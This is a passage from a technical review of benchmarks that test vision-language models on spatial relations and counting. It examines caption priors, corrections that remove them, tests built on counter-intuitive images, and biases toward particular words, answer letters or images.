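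Chung and colleagues independently developed nearly the same correction, but their results are harder to interpret. The correction raised LLaVA's text score on Winoground from 27.0% to 32.3%, while the score of BLIP-2 with the language model OPT fell from 23.3% to 22.8%. LLaVA's image score also rose, from 24.7% to 31.8%. Removing a prior can't cause that rise, because a caption's prior is the same for both images. It probably occurred because their uncorrected score averages the words' probabilities, while the corrected one averages logarithms. This difference may also account for part of the gain in the text score.

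Two of their other experiments used OFA, a model that can write captions, to test whether the correction helps most when the prior misleads. On VALSE's counting items, the correction raised OFA's accuracy from 65.4% to 70.0% when the numbers were balanced, and from 66.8% to 76.7% when the true captions had large numbers and the distractors had small, more familiar ones. They also showed OFA 723 gray pictures of 20 kinds of fruit and vegetables, with captions such as "This tomato is gray" and "This tomato is red". OFA on average preferred the natural color for about a third of the kinds before the correction, and for only one after it.

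### The correction as a remedy

A tester has to know how often each caption is right before choosing α. On ARO's COCO word-order items, the same model scores 99.4% or 32.4% depending on α. The 99.4% mostly measures the prior, as the blind scores had shown. The 32.4% is closer to a measure of vision, but its accuracy depends on the estimate of P(t).

Tuning α on labelled items doesn't solve this problem, because the chosen α also depends on how well the test's wording alone predicts the correct caption. On all four ARO rows, the tuned score is almost the same as the uncorrected score, so tuning has kept the prior. The rise from 91.0% to 97.4% on SugarCrepe's Add items doesn't prove better vision either, because a blind captioner scores about as well on them.

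Removing the prior can also make a model less accurate in ordinary use. Suppose a model must tell whether a mug is on or under a table. Its visual evidence favors the correct answer by four to one in 80% of photographs, and the wrong answer by four to one in the rest. The caption prior favors "on" by nine to one, which outweighs the visual evidence, so the uncorrected model always answers "on". It scores 90% on ordinary photographs, where nine mugs in ten are on the table, and 50% on a test with equal numbers of mugs on and under tables. With the prior removed, it scores 80% on both, which is a better measure of its vision.

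A gain on short answers also does not carry over to longer text. When LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote whole captions, Shin's correction did not reduce mentions of objects that weren't in the picture, and one measure of such mentions rose significantly.

### Caption priors on What'sUp

What'sUp meets the condition for full correction exactly, because each of the four captions in a set is correct for one image. Contrastive models don't provide P(t), so Kamath and colleagues instead subtracted each caption's average score over COCO photographs. This removes the caption offset only if the offset is the same for the COCO photographs as for the test photographs. The table adds Subset B and five more models to the result given earlier for the smaller CLIP model. RoBERTaCLIP is a CLIP model whose text encoder started from the language model RoBERTa, and CoCa is the model that CoCa-Caption derives from.

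| Before → after, percent | Subset A | A, pairs | Subset B | B, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.3 → 29.4 | 0.5 → 8.7 | 31.6 → 30.6 | 1.0 → 2.5 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 26.5 → 31.1 | 1.0 → 5.8 | 25.7 → 25.2 | 2.0 → 5.4 |
| NegCLIP | 32.5 → 31.1 | 5.3 → 7.8 | 36.3 → 34.8 | 2.0 → 2.0 |
| RoBERTaCLIP | 25.2 → 24.3 | 2.4 → 0.0 | 25.0 → 26.0 | 0.0 → 1.5 |
| CoCa | 29.4 → 34.2 | 2.4 → 6.3 | 29.4 → 30.4 | 3.9 → 0.5 |
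| CoCa-Caption | 25.5 → 26.7 | 1.9 → 3.9 | 22.8 → 26.2 | 0.0 → 2.0 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 6.3 | 25.0 | 6.3 |

Over both subsets, the smaller CLIP model fell from 31.0% to 30.0%. Its gain in pair accuracy on Subset A is the largest in the table, but leaves it only slightly above guessing. The larger CLIP model and CoCa each gained almost five points on Subset A, so the offsets had been lowering their accuracy there. On Subset B, every model stayed below the pair accuracy expected from guessing.

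The correction helped slightly more on COCO-spatial, with priors from Visual Genome photographs. The smaller CLIP model's accuracy rose from 47.4% to 54.0%, and the other five models gained between 0.3 and 4.1 points. On GQA-spatial, no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.5 points. Chance is 50% on both tests.

Kamath and colleagues concluded that textual priors can't be the whole reason for the models' failures. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because their estimate of the prior may have been poor. Most COCO photographs show neither a mug nor a table, so a caption's average score over them may differ from its offset on photographs that show both. A poor estimate can greatly reduce performance. In Lin and colleagues' results on COCO, the choice of images made the difference between 24.4% and 46.2%.

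Later experiments remove the offset without estimating it. In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026) gave ten contrastive models a caption and two photographs of the same objects from Subset A, and checked whether the matching photograph scored higher. The offset cancels because both scores use the same caption. The models averaged 50.2% accuracy on left and right, against a chance level of 50%, and ranged from 50.5% to 72.8% on the vertical relations.

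If a model scores one photograph higher whatever the caption, this test could still miss a weak ability. Zhu and colleagues' GroupMatch score also cancels that image bias, and CLIP still scored above chance on Subset A only for "on" and "under". The 2023 conclusion therefore holds for left and right, but for "on" and "under", caption offsets hid a real but limited ability in at least some models.

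Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also tested whether the image vectors encode left and right. They subtracted the vector of each photograph's mirror image from its own, leaving only what changes when left and right are swapped. A simple classifier trained on the result identified the relation in 77% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. The image vectors therefore contain the information, but it barely affects the matching score, because the difference between a "left" caption's vector and a "right" caption's is almost perpendicular to the direction that encodes it. Subtracting a constant from each caption's score can't fix this, because it doesn't change either direction. Better wording hardly helped either. After a search through a million captions, nine of the ten models remained near chance, and the best captions found for the tenth reached a median of 67.8% on object pairs held out from the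 search.

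## Images that contradict the usual relation

Another way to deal with a textual prior is to test models only on pictures in which the likely answer is wrong. In What'sUp, each relation is right for one photograph in four, so a model that always names the default relation scores 25%, the same as guessing. If every photograph showed the mug under the table, a model that always answered "on" would score zero.

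### One model on three kinds of set

Suppose the mug is always either on or under the table. It is on the table in 90 of 100 photographs in an ordinary set, in 50 in a balanced set and in none in a contradicting set. The table shows how four models would do, in percent:

| Model | Ordinary | Balanced | Contradicting | Usual minus unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "on" | 90 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
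| Answers "on" out of habit 40% of the time, otherwise reads the picture with 90% accuracy | 90 | 74 | 54 | 40 |
| Always reads the picture, with 90% accuracy | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Always answers "under" | 10 | 50 | 100 | −100 |

The last column is the model's accuracy on usual pictures minus its accuracy on unusual ones, and it equals the share of answers given out of habit. To see why, let r be that share and a the accuracy when the model reads the picture:

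usual = r + (1 − r) × a

unusual = (1 − r) × a

usual − unusual = r

This assumes that the model reads both kinds of picture equally well. If its accuracy on unusual pictures is a′, which is lower than a, the gap becomes r + (1 − r) × (a − a′) and overstates the habit.

A balanced set can also show the gap in accuracy between usual and unusual relations, but only if researchers report each relation separately. An overall score of 74% could also come from a model that doesn't favor the usual relation and is 74% accurate on both. Qwen3-VL-8B has almost no gap on What'sUp's "on" and "under" photographs, because it chose the right caption for nearly all of them. A contradicting set contains only unusual relations, so the images of usual relations needed for the comparison have to come from another source.

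### ViLP and ContraSense

In *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) present ViLP, a test of 300 questions with three generated pictures each. One picture matches the answer that the words suggest, and the other two require different answers. For example, a question about the shape of a soccer ball comes with a sphere, a cube and a torus. The model has to answer in one word, without being given options. In one version of the test, a sentence before the question states the usual fact, here that soccer balls are spheres.

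| Percent correct | Usual, with fact | Unusual, with fact | Gap | Usual, no fact | Unusual, no fact | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7 | 98.3 | 1.3 | 96.7 | 98.7 | −2.0 |
| GPT-4o, text only | 92.3 | 0.0 | 92.3 | 71.3 | 0.2 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4o | 91.0 | 66.2 | 24.8 | 87.7 | 56.0 | 31.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3 | 70.0 | 14.3 | 86.7 | 59.3 | 27.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 81.0 | 35.3 | 45.7 | 73.7 | 41.5 | 32.2 |

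The text-only row confirms that the words favor the usual answer and almost never reveal the others. Stating the usual fact widened LLaVA's gap but narrowed GPT-4o's, so the size of the gap depends on the question's wording as well as the model. Luo and colleagues suspect that a stronger model uses the fact to work out which feature to look at.

A small gap can also be misleading. LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 3.0% on the usual pictures and 1.7% on the unusual ones because it rarely followed the instruction to answer in one word. Counting its longer answers raises the scores to 93.3% and 45.0%, a gap of 48 points.

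*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContraSense, a newer and larger set. GPT-4.1 invented scenes that defy common sense, such as a cat larger than a house, and an image generator drew them. Five people checked the results and kept 4,698 of 18,000 candidate items. There are six types of question with five options each, and the main score counts a picture as correct only if the model gets all six right. GPT-4.1 scored 60.0% on these scenes and 86.1% on a set of normal ones, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 54.0% and 92.0%. Across the eight models tested, scores were 26 to 45 points lower on the unusual scenes than on the normal ones. People scored 96.0% on the unusual scenes.

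These gaps are harder to interpret than ViLP's, because the normal set uses different scenes and partly different questions. Part of the normal score didn't require a picture, since the models still averaged more than 95% correct on the normal set's commonsense questions when the researchers replaced the pictures with noise.

The researchers report separate scores for a hand-picked batch of relation questions whose correct answers are unexpected. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 60.0%, LLaVA-NeXT-8B 47.6%, GPT-4.1 45.7%, GPT-4o 39.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 30.5%, where chance is 20%. These scores fit a batch of 105 questions, which would give each a margin of error of nearly ten points, so the order of the middle three is uncertain. The paper has no matching relation scores for normal scenes, so readers cannot calculate the gap between normal and unexpected relations.

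### Each model's own prior in ViSiP-Bench

ViLP and ContraSense rely on the assumption that models have the same priors as people. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that models agree on the likely answer less than 80% of the time. When asked the color of a dolphin without a picture, one small model chose pink, so a picture of a pink dolphin would not contradict its prior.

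Their test, ViSiP-Bench, has 4,500 items that show rare but real things, such as a square watermelon. Each model first answers the four-option question without the picture, and that answer counts as its prior. The researchers then drop the items it got right blind and calculate two scores from the rest:

prior adherence = share of items on which the model keeps its blind answer after receiving the picture

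filtered accuracy = share of items it answers correctly with the picture

A third measure, for models whose probabilities are available, records how far the picture raises the log-odds of the right answer.

The models' blind answers were right on only 22 to 381 of the 4,500 items, compared with about 1,125 for random guessing, as expected from a set designed to contradict the prior. GPT-5.5 had the lowest prior adherence, 26.0%, and a filtered accuracy of 69.9%. Of its errors, which made up 30.1% of the items, 87% matched its blind answer. That share would have been a third if the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options. The prior therefore still seems to influence GPT-5.5's errors, even though its adherence is close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

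In the paper's results, larger models resisted their priors better, although the paper concludes that they do not. In the InternVL3.5 family, prior adherence fell from 51.5% with 2 billion parameters to 30.0% with 38 billion. In every family, adherence fell with each increase in model size in all six subject categories. In "time and space", the category closest to spatial relations, adherence was 32.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 11.9% for GPT-5.5.

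### Two instructions for one picture in WhatIfVis

A model may also follow its prior because the question is ambiguous. "How many legs does a horse have?" can be answered sensibly without the picture. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) remove this ambiguity with WhatIfVis, a set of 3,049 items taken partly from older tests, including ViLP. They ask each question twice, once telling the model to consider only the image and once telling it to ignore the image. An item counts only if the model prefers the right answer both times. In a text version, a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is surrounded by the iceberg" replaces the picture.

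| Six open models, average percent correct | Picture | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the picture or sentence when told to | 45.7 | 73.9 |
| Ignores it when told to | 68.9 | 69.5 |
| Both | 14.7 | 43.4 |
| Both, spatial-temporal items only | 20.8 | 50.0 |

Because the score compares only two candidate answers, chance is 50% for each instruction and 25% for getting both right. The models' 14.7% is below chance, which suggests that they often gave the same answer whatever the instruction. They were about equally good at ignoring pictures and sentences, but much worse at following pictures than at following sentences. This comparison favors text, since the sentence states the answer directly. The "spatial-temporal" items also differ from those in What'sUp. They are about what surrounds or characterizes a thing, for example, rather than whether it is to the left or right of another.

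The researchers also tested whether the models' internal image vectors contained the unusual detail. They trained an image generator on ordinary pictures to redraw a picture from these vectors. For animals with the wrong number of legs, which the models almost never counted correctly, the redrawn picture had the altered number in 93% to 98% of cases, so the information had reached the last layer. This doesn't prove that the models could have used the information to count correctly, because a trained generator may extract details that the models can't use.

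### Rotated CT scans in MIRP

MIRP is a medical test of relative position that separates knowledge of anatomy from reading the image. Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025, *Your other Left!*) randomly rotated and flipped 4,878 slices from abdominal CT scans. They asked questions such as whether the left kidney is below the stomach, with equal numbers of yes and no answers. Some rotated slices still agree with the textbook arrangement, so the set is balanced rather than made up only of images that contradict it.

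They then scored the same left/right answers twice, once against the slice as shown and once against normal anatomy:

| Percent correct | Against the image | Against normal anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 75.7 |
| Pixtral | 50.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| Janus Pro | 49.0 | 49.3 |

All four models do equally badly in the image column, but GPT-4o was evidently answering from anatomical knowledge, while Janus Pro was close to guessing whether judged by the image or by usual anatomy. Part of GPT-4o's result may come from reading "left" as the patient's left, as radiologists do, although it was instructed to go by the image.

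A second experiment supports the view that the organ names mislead the model. With a letter printed on each organ, GPT-4o scored 59.7% when the question gave both name and letter, and more than 85% when it gave only the letters. The letters were visible both times, so the names must have caused the model to make errors about positions it could read.

### Are unusual pictures simply harder?

A five-legged puma might be harder to recognize than an ordinary one, which would widen the gap between a model's accuracy on ordinary and altered pictures even without a textual prior. Researchers usually check for this by testing people. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) has 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears. People saw each picture for a few seconds and scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones,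 while 16 models averaged 91.6% and 49.5%. The human scores are based on majority votes of 25 people, so individuals probably did somewhat worse.

The difference in difficulty can be larger with real pictures. For *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues collected 100 medical images of rare anatomy and 100 of typical anatomy. Medical students scored 91.2% on typical and 83.0% on rare anatomy, a gap of 8 points. GPT-5 scored 79.9% and 43.9%, a gap of 36 points. If the added difficulty of the rare images lowered GPT-5's score by as much as the students', it would explain less than a quarter of GPT-5's gap.

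In CounterCount, 77% of the errors on altered pictures were the usual number, whereas plain miscounting should produce a variety of wrong numbers. The pattern is even clearer in *PriVE-Bench*, a similar test described in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026). On its altered counting pictures, GPT-5 gave the right answer 15.1% of the time, the usual answer 84.5% and anything else 0.4%.

But the prior in these tests can also come from the image. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, accuracy hardly changed. The models apparently recognized the parrot in the picture and recalled how many legs parrots have. The gap therefore measures reliance on expectations in general, not only on those that come from the text.

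### Clues in the pictures, and models that expect a trick

Unusual scenes usually have to come from an image generator, and a model may detect that a picture looks artificial. Consistent with this concern, Luo and colleagues found that more realistic pictures can make ViLP harder. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one generator for both its usual and its unusual pictures, as does CounterCount. ViSiP-Bench mixes web photographs with generated pictures in several styles, and MIRP avoids the problem by rotating real scans.

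A model that has learned to avoid the likely answer on trick questions can also score well without using the picture. This strategy scores 100% on a contradicting set with two options, and raises the expected score of a blind guess from 25% to 33% with four. Mayer and colleagues saw something similar when they asked three models for clinical decisions. The models tended to choose the cautious option, which was right for rare anatomy and wrong for typical anatomy, so they did much better on the rare cases without having recognized them.

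The tests differ in how well they protect against these problems:

| Test | Usual pictures for comparison | People, unusual pictures | Protection against avoiding the likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLP | Same questions | 98.3% | Reports usual pictures too |
| ContraSense | Separate normal set | 96.0% | Weak, as some questions ask about the oddity |
| ViSiP-Bench | None | – | Neutral wording |
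| WhatIfVis | None | – | Also asks for the usual answer |
| MIRP | Some of the rotated slices | – | Equal numbers of "yes" and "no" |

Comparing altered pictures with usual ones can still mislead if the answer format favors one set. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that five models scored 100% on original pictures and 25.1% on altered ones when asked questions such as whether an animal had four legs. The right answer was always "yes" for the originals and "no" for the altered ones, so a general tendency to say "yes" would also produce a large gap.

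A warning can help a model without making it avoid likely answers. Alzahrani and colleagues told models that some pictures were altered and that they should count only what was visible. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points on altered pictures and hardly changed on usual ones, where it would have fallen if the models had simply avoided likely answers. Wang and colleagues showed models 16 solved examples, balanced between usual and unusual pictures where possible. On spatial relations, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 12.3 points on unusual pictures and 2.9 on usual ones, so it could evidently already read some of these relations but had not relied on the picture.

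### When following the prior is sensible

When a blurred image shows what may be a mug beside a table, it is reasonable to guess that the mug is on the table, because mugs are more often on tables than beside them. The same reasoning applies to medical scans. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are fused, so even if a poor scan gives 100-to-1 evidence of fusion, two separate kidneys are still about five times as likely. A test set made up of images that contradict the usual relation counts the reasonable guess as an error every time, so a low score on it doesn't predict how often a model will be wrong in ordinary use.

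This defense works only for unclear images. ViSiP-Bench's reviewers accepted only pictures that clearly supported a single answer, and people's scores on ViLP and CounterCount show that the pictures in those sets are easy to read. Models also don't always fall back on the prior when they should. When Luo and colleagues blurred or pixelated ViLP's pictures, accuracy on the usual ones was only around 50%, and GPT-4o did worse on them than with no picture. If it had relied on the words when it couldn't make out the picture, it would have kept its text-only score of 92.3%.

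Training a model to rely less on its priors can also make it less accurate on ordinary photographs. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues tried a method that penalizes the answers Qwen3-VL-8B would give without a picture. Prior adherence fell from 42.7% to 32.1%, but accuracy on RealWorldQA, a test with ordinary photographs, fell from 71.5% to 53.1%. Fine-tuning the model on sentences about rare but real situations reduced prior adherence to 35.1% and left RealWorldQA accuracy almost unchanged at 71.7%.

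## Biases that remain when the words give nothing away

On a fully balanced set such as What'sUp, no program can beat chance using the captions alone. A model can still favor one relation word, one answer position or one photograph for reasons unrelated to what is usual in the world. Such a preference can hide a relation the model has detected. In a less carefully controlled test, it can also make the model appear to have an ability it lacks.

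### Favoring one relation word

When Mostajabdaveh and Zhou had contrastive models choose between two opposite captions, some results were as lopsided as 99% correct on photographs of one relation and 7% on photographs of the other. A model with these scores chose nearly the same caption every time, even though its average accuracy of 53% is close to chance. A caption offset is enough to produce this pattern, which becomes visible when accuracy is reported separately for each relation.

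Models that answer in words can have the same problem with "true" and "yes". In *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) rendered 4,032 images of two objects side by side on a table, one for each ordered pair from a set of 64 largely unrelated objects. They asked models whether statements such as "the blender is to the left of the cupcake" were true. InstructBLIP judged 73% of the true statements correctly but only 23% of the false ones, so it said "true" about three times in four whatever the image showed.

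The paper also reports that InstructBLIP chose "left" in only 7% of its answers to a multiple-choice version, but these figures are doubtful because they imply that at least 77% of its answers were correct, while the paper gives an accuracy of 16%. Perhaps many replies matched none of the options.

### An added word that captures the answer

Ma and colleagues investigated the failures mentioned earlier, in which a model chooses correctly between "left" and "right" but switches to "behind" when that becomes a third option. They picked 55 cases, each a combination of a model, an image set and particular relation words. In each case, the model got every image right with two options, whichever order the options came in, but its accuracy fell by at least 80 percentage points when a third relation was added. Seven of the nine models tested had such cases. Because the researchers selected extreme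 failures, the cases help to explain the problem but don't show how common it is.

To test whether any extra option makes a question harder, the researchers replaced the added relation with an unrelated word: "quartz", "violin" or "lantern". Accuracy fell by 16.7 points on average, compared with 97.8 points for the added relation. When a model erred after a relation was added, it chose that relation 97.7% of the time, but it almost never chose the unrelated words. Accuracy still fell from 100% to 16.3% when the added relation replaced the original wrong option, leaving two options, so the number of options wasn't the cause either.

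The researchers then searched for the point inside the models where the answer goes wrong:

1. They compared which parts of the image the models attended to with two and with three options. The patterns were almost identical, with an average correlation of 0.978.
2. They trained a simple classifier to read the relation from a model's internal state at the end of the prompt. On questions that the models had answered wrongly, it named the true relation 99.8% of the time. With a blank image it was right 13.7% of the time, below the 25% expected by chance.
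3. They copied the internal state at the end of the two-option prompt into the same model while it processed the three-option prompt. From about 60% of the way through the network's layers, this restored the right answer. Copying in the other direction made correct answers wrong.
4. They set selected parts of the internal state at the added word to zero. In InternVL2-1B, removing 100 of the 896 values at one early layer raised accuracy on the selected failures from zero to above 80%. Past the middle of the network, the same operation no longer helped, because the word's influence had already moved to the end of the prompt.

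The classifier shows only that the information was present, but the copying and zeroing experiments changed the answers, which is evidence about causes. These experiments locate the error in the language part of these models, after the image has supplied the right relation. The researchers don't claim to have traced the whole mechanism.

### A repair trained on one pair of objects

If the fault is in the language part, training that part alone should help. Ma and colleagues kept the vision part fixed and trained on 81,600 examples built from newly rendered scenes of a torus and a pyramid. Each example paired the correct answer letter with a wrong one, and they used Direct Preference Optimization, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer of each pair. Every relation word and every letter was the preferred answer as often as the rejected one, so a model could not improve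 by favoring a particular word or letter.

On the 55 cases, accuracy with three options rose from 2.2% to 91.7%, and accuracy with all four relations rose from 3.8% to 81.6%. Accuracy with two options stayed at almost 100%. Telling the models to look carefully or to eliminate wrong options had much less effect, and accuracy with three options reached only 10.7% under the best of three instructions.

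The gains also carried over to photographs. The next table gives results for What'sUp's Subset B and for VSR, a set of ordinary COCO photographs from Liu, Emerson and Collier's *Visual Spatial Reasoning*. A photograph counts as correct only if the model chooses the right option in all 24 orders of the four options.

| Percent correct, before → after | Subset B | VSR |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.4 → 56.0 | 8.9 → 16.6 |
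| InternVL2.5-1B | 39.2 → 73.4 | 13.7 → 22.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 71.6 → 90.7 | 34.6 → 43.9 |

The training also raised average accuracy with four options from 74.2% to 81.2% on the Subset A photographs of "on" and "under", although it had not included those relations.

Only part of this improvement comes from resisting an added word. Across six image sets, average accuracy also rose from 64.9% to 84.9% on two-option questions, which have no third word. Some models probably became less sensitive to the order of the options, which raises accuracy under the strict scoring.

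A model can still prefer certain words when the question lists no options. When asked for a one-word answer to such a question, LLaVA-NeXT-7B (Mistral) answered "right" for all 1,500 images in which one object was in front of the other. The researchers don't assume that this bias has the same cause as the failures with an added option.

### Preferences for a letter or a position

A model that answers multiple-choice questions may favor the letter "A" or whichever option comes first. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas, 2025) separates these biases by listing the options as A, B, C, D and then as D, C, B, A. A model that favors the letter still chooses "A" when it comes last, while a model that favors the first position switches to "D".

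The questions asked which description fitted a photograph, such as one of a bird or a car, and each letter was correct equally often. LLaVA-1.5-13B chose the letters about equally when the wrong descriptions were very different from the right one. When the wrong descriptions were very similar to it, the model chose "A" nearly three times as often as it was correct, in either arrangement. A letter preference may therefore go unnoticed on easy questions and affect the result on hard ones.

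One remedy for a model's preference for certain answer letters resembles subtracting a caption offset. It averages the probabilities that the model gives to the four letters, once over prompts without meaningful content and once over a tenth of the real questions. It then subtracts this average preference from the model's scores, subtracting more when the model is less confident. The method needs access to the scores and a sample in which the correct letters are balanced. If they are unbalanced, it may remove a tendency that reflects the correct answers.

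Asking each question with its options in every order requires no such access, although four options take 24 runs per photograph. From these runs, Ma and colleagues divided accuracy when the right answer was in its worst position by accuracy when it was in its best. In the Qwen models, the ratio was at least 0.85 on every image set. In the LLaVA models, it fell as low as 0.33, and the first position was always the best. Option order also affects word preferences. In the 55 cases, an added relation lowered accuracy by 72 points when it came first and by 24 when it came last.

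### Favoring one photograph

Having a model choose between photographs removes the caption offset but not the image offset, which is a preference for one photograph regardless of the caption. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou used two tests of this kind. The first is photo-pair ranking, described earlier, in which the model chooses between two photographs of the same objects for one caption. The choice is repeated with the other caption, so a model that always favors the same photograph is right once and wrong once, and its preference can't raise its score above 50%.

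In mirror ranking, a model ranks a photograph against its mirror image, which differs only in having left and right swapped. This also works for photographs that are not part of a matched pair. However, the original is always the right choice for the true caption, so a model that scores unaltered photographs higher regardless of the caption would do well.

The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with the opposite caption. A model that uses the relation should now choose the flipped version. For the vertical relations, they turned photographs upside down. One CLIP model preferred the upright version 68.9% of the time with the true caption and 66.0% of the time with the opposite caption, so nearly all of its apparent success was a preference for upright photographs.

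The control also explained odd results for left and right. One model, DFN-B, chose the original photograph over its mirrored copy 63.1% of the time with the true caption and 62.1% with the opposite one. SigLIP2-so400m favored the mirrored copy, choosing the original only 35.0% of the time with either caption. After the researchers allowed for such preferences, all ten models scored between 47.1% and 51.0% on the effect of the caption, where 50% means no effect, and every margin of error included 50%.

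### Rotating the arrangement by quarter turns

"On" and "under" involve support and gravity as well as position. A mug on a table rests on the table, while a mug under it stands on the floor, so a model might distinguish the photographs by what supports the mug. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou avoided this by cutting two objects out of COCO photographs and pasting them onto a plain background. They rotated the line between the objects around a fixed center in 90-degree steps, keeping both objects upright. The four images show one object to the right of the other, above it, to its left and below it. The left and right images differ only in that the objects have swapped places.

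The researchers made 300 such sets and trained simple classifiers to predict the arrangement from each model's image vector. They tested each classifier only on sets left out of its training. The table shows the range over ten models.

| Percent correct | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side or one above the other, from the image vector | 99.8–100 | 50 |
| Which object is on the left, from the image vector | 46.3–58.7 | 50 |
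| All four relations, from the image vector | 47.5–50.8 | 25 |
| All four relations, by ordinary caption matching | 25.2–31.1 | 25 |
| All four relations, from the separate image patches | 81.1–98.6 | 25 |

A classifier that knows whether the objects are side by side, but has to guess which is on the left, gets half of the four relations right, which almost exactly matches the result in the third row.

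The last row shows where the missing information went. These models first compute a vector for each small patch of the image, then pool the patch vectors into one image vector. The patches still contain which object is where, and pooling loses it. The researchers read the patches without any training by computing, for each object name,

M(t) = (x₁⟨p₁, t⟩ + x₂⟨p₂, t⟩ + … + x_N⟨p_N, t⟩) / N

Here pⱼ is the vector of patch j, t is the vector for a phrase like "a photo of a mug", and ⟨pⱼ, t⟩ measures how well they match. The horizontal position xⱼ runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. If M is lower for the mug than for the table, the mug is on the left.

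A simple classifier can miss information stored in a complicated form, so the researchers also tried three kinds of nonlinear classifier. Of 80 results, 79 were between 42.7% and 58.7%, and the other was 61.3%. The same classifiers recovered an artificial signal of equal strength at least 97.8% of the time, so they would probably have found a real one in a comparable form. Replacing the plain background with blurred photographs didn't restore the information. The partial exception was an older CLIP model, RN50, which reached 62.8% on a subset of the images.

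### Information that captions don't reach

For the photographs in Subset A, by contrast, the earlier classifier test by Mostajabdaveh and Zhou showed that the image vectors contain information about left and right, although ordinary caption matching is at chance. Classifiers trained on what changes when a photograph is mirrored were right 77.1% to 99.0% of the time on new object pairs, and 65.0% to 93.7% of the time when given the whole image vector.

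A benchmark score near chance can mean that the image vector doesn't contain the relation, or that it does but the comparison with the captions misses it. Someone who searches for "a dog to the left of a sofa" gets equally poor results in either case, but a better way of comparing the vector with captions can help only in the second.

Adding more spatial captions did not teach models to tell left from right in the researchers' own training runs. They trained 24 small CLIP models on 373,528 images, varying the share of captions that stated a true relation from none to all. Accuracy on left and right averaged 50.0% and did not rise with that share. In another experiment, they put each image into the same training batch as its mirror image, with "left" and "right" swapped in the caption. Accuracy was still between 47.1% and 52.9%. This supports the earlier doubt that easy batches alone caused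 CLIP's failure, although these models trained on far less data than CLIP did.

Reading the patches worked in both situations. On Subset A, it chose the original over the mirror image 89.3% to 99.0% of the time. In a collection of 118,287 COCO photographs, ordinary matching ranked a photograph with the correct left/right arrangement above one with the reverse 51.0% to 52.7% of the time. Adding the patch measure raised this to between 80.8% and 96.2%. But the method requires identifying which words name the objects and the relation, and when a simple program extracted them, the method slightly worsened ordinary caption search.

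The classifier can also succeed on What'sUp even if the image vector doesn't record where both objects are. The table or chair stays in the middle of the picture, and only the smaller object moves. The side on which that object appears gives the published answer for 101 of the 102 pairs the researchers could check, and the remaining pair has its labels reversed. In the rotated composites, both objects move, and the vector no longer contains the answer.

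### Whose left?

When a chair faces the camera, its own left is the viewer's right, so a caption using "left" or "right" can be true from one point of view and false from the other. What'sUp always uses the viewer's left, so a model that uses the chair's left gets the question wrong even if it has located both objects.

*Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang et al., 2024) tested this with COMFORT, a set of rendered scenes. In one part, a basketball moves in steps of 10 degrees around an object with a clear front, such as a car or a sofa, while a person stands nearby facing another way. "Left" can mean left from the viewpoint of the camera, the person or the object. When the question didn't specify a viewpoint, six of the nine models mostly used the camera's, which is also the usual choice in English. The other three, all related to BLIP, showed no clear preference.

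Most models could not switch to another point of view when told to. GPT-4o scored 78.3% when asked about the camera's view and averaged about 51% on the other two points of view, where chance is 50%. Some results also reflect a preference for "yes". Both versions of InstructBLIP scored 47.2% from every point of view, the same as a program that always answers "yes".

Languages also differ in what "in front of" means. In English, the ball "in front of" another ball is the one nearer to the viewer, but in Hausa, a West African language, it is usually the farther one. GPT-4o followed the English convention in both languages, so scoring on a translated version of Subset B could mark a correct Hausa answer wrong or an incorrect one right.

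People don't always use the viewer's left either. Liu and colleagues examined 616 true captions about left and right in VSR, where annotators could accept a caption from either point of view. Of these, 84% were true only from the viewer's point of view, 11% only from the object's, and 5% from both. In *AlloEgo-VLM*, Chen and Wei (2026) report that models often answer inconsistently when a question leaves the point of view open, and they train models on answers labelled by point of view. A test can avoid the ambiguity by stating the point of view in the question or by using objects without a front.

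### From bare tabletops to ordinary photographs

What'sUp has few objects and uncluttered scenes, so a model can succeed with simple rules that would fail elsewhere, such as locating only the smaller object. The images that Khemlani and colleagues rendered reduce this problem because each of the 64 objects appears on both sides and with every other object, but their scenes are just as uncluttered.

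What'sUp has also been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on its photographs and answers, and a high score can't show whether they did. When given three options, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly in every option order for 92.2% of the images in Subset B, but for only 84% to 86% of those in the three sets that Ma and colleagues rendered for their study. Familiarity with the photographs or the difference between photographs and renders could explain this gap. Images made after a model's training would be a better check, as long as their makers keep them private until the test.

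VSR shows how far results from the bare scenes hold in COCO photographs, which are often cluttered. It has 10,972 examples covering 66 relations. Annotators saw two photographs of the same kinds of object and chose a relation that was true in only one. Two people who later judged 500 of the examples averaged 95.4% accuracy.

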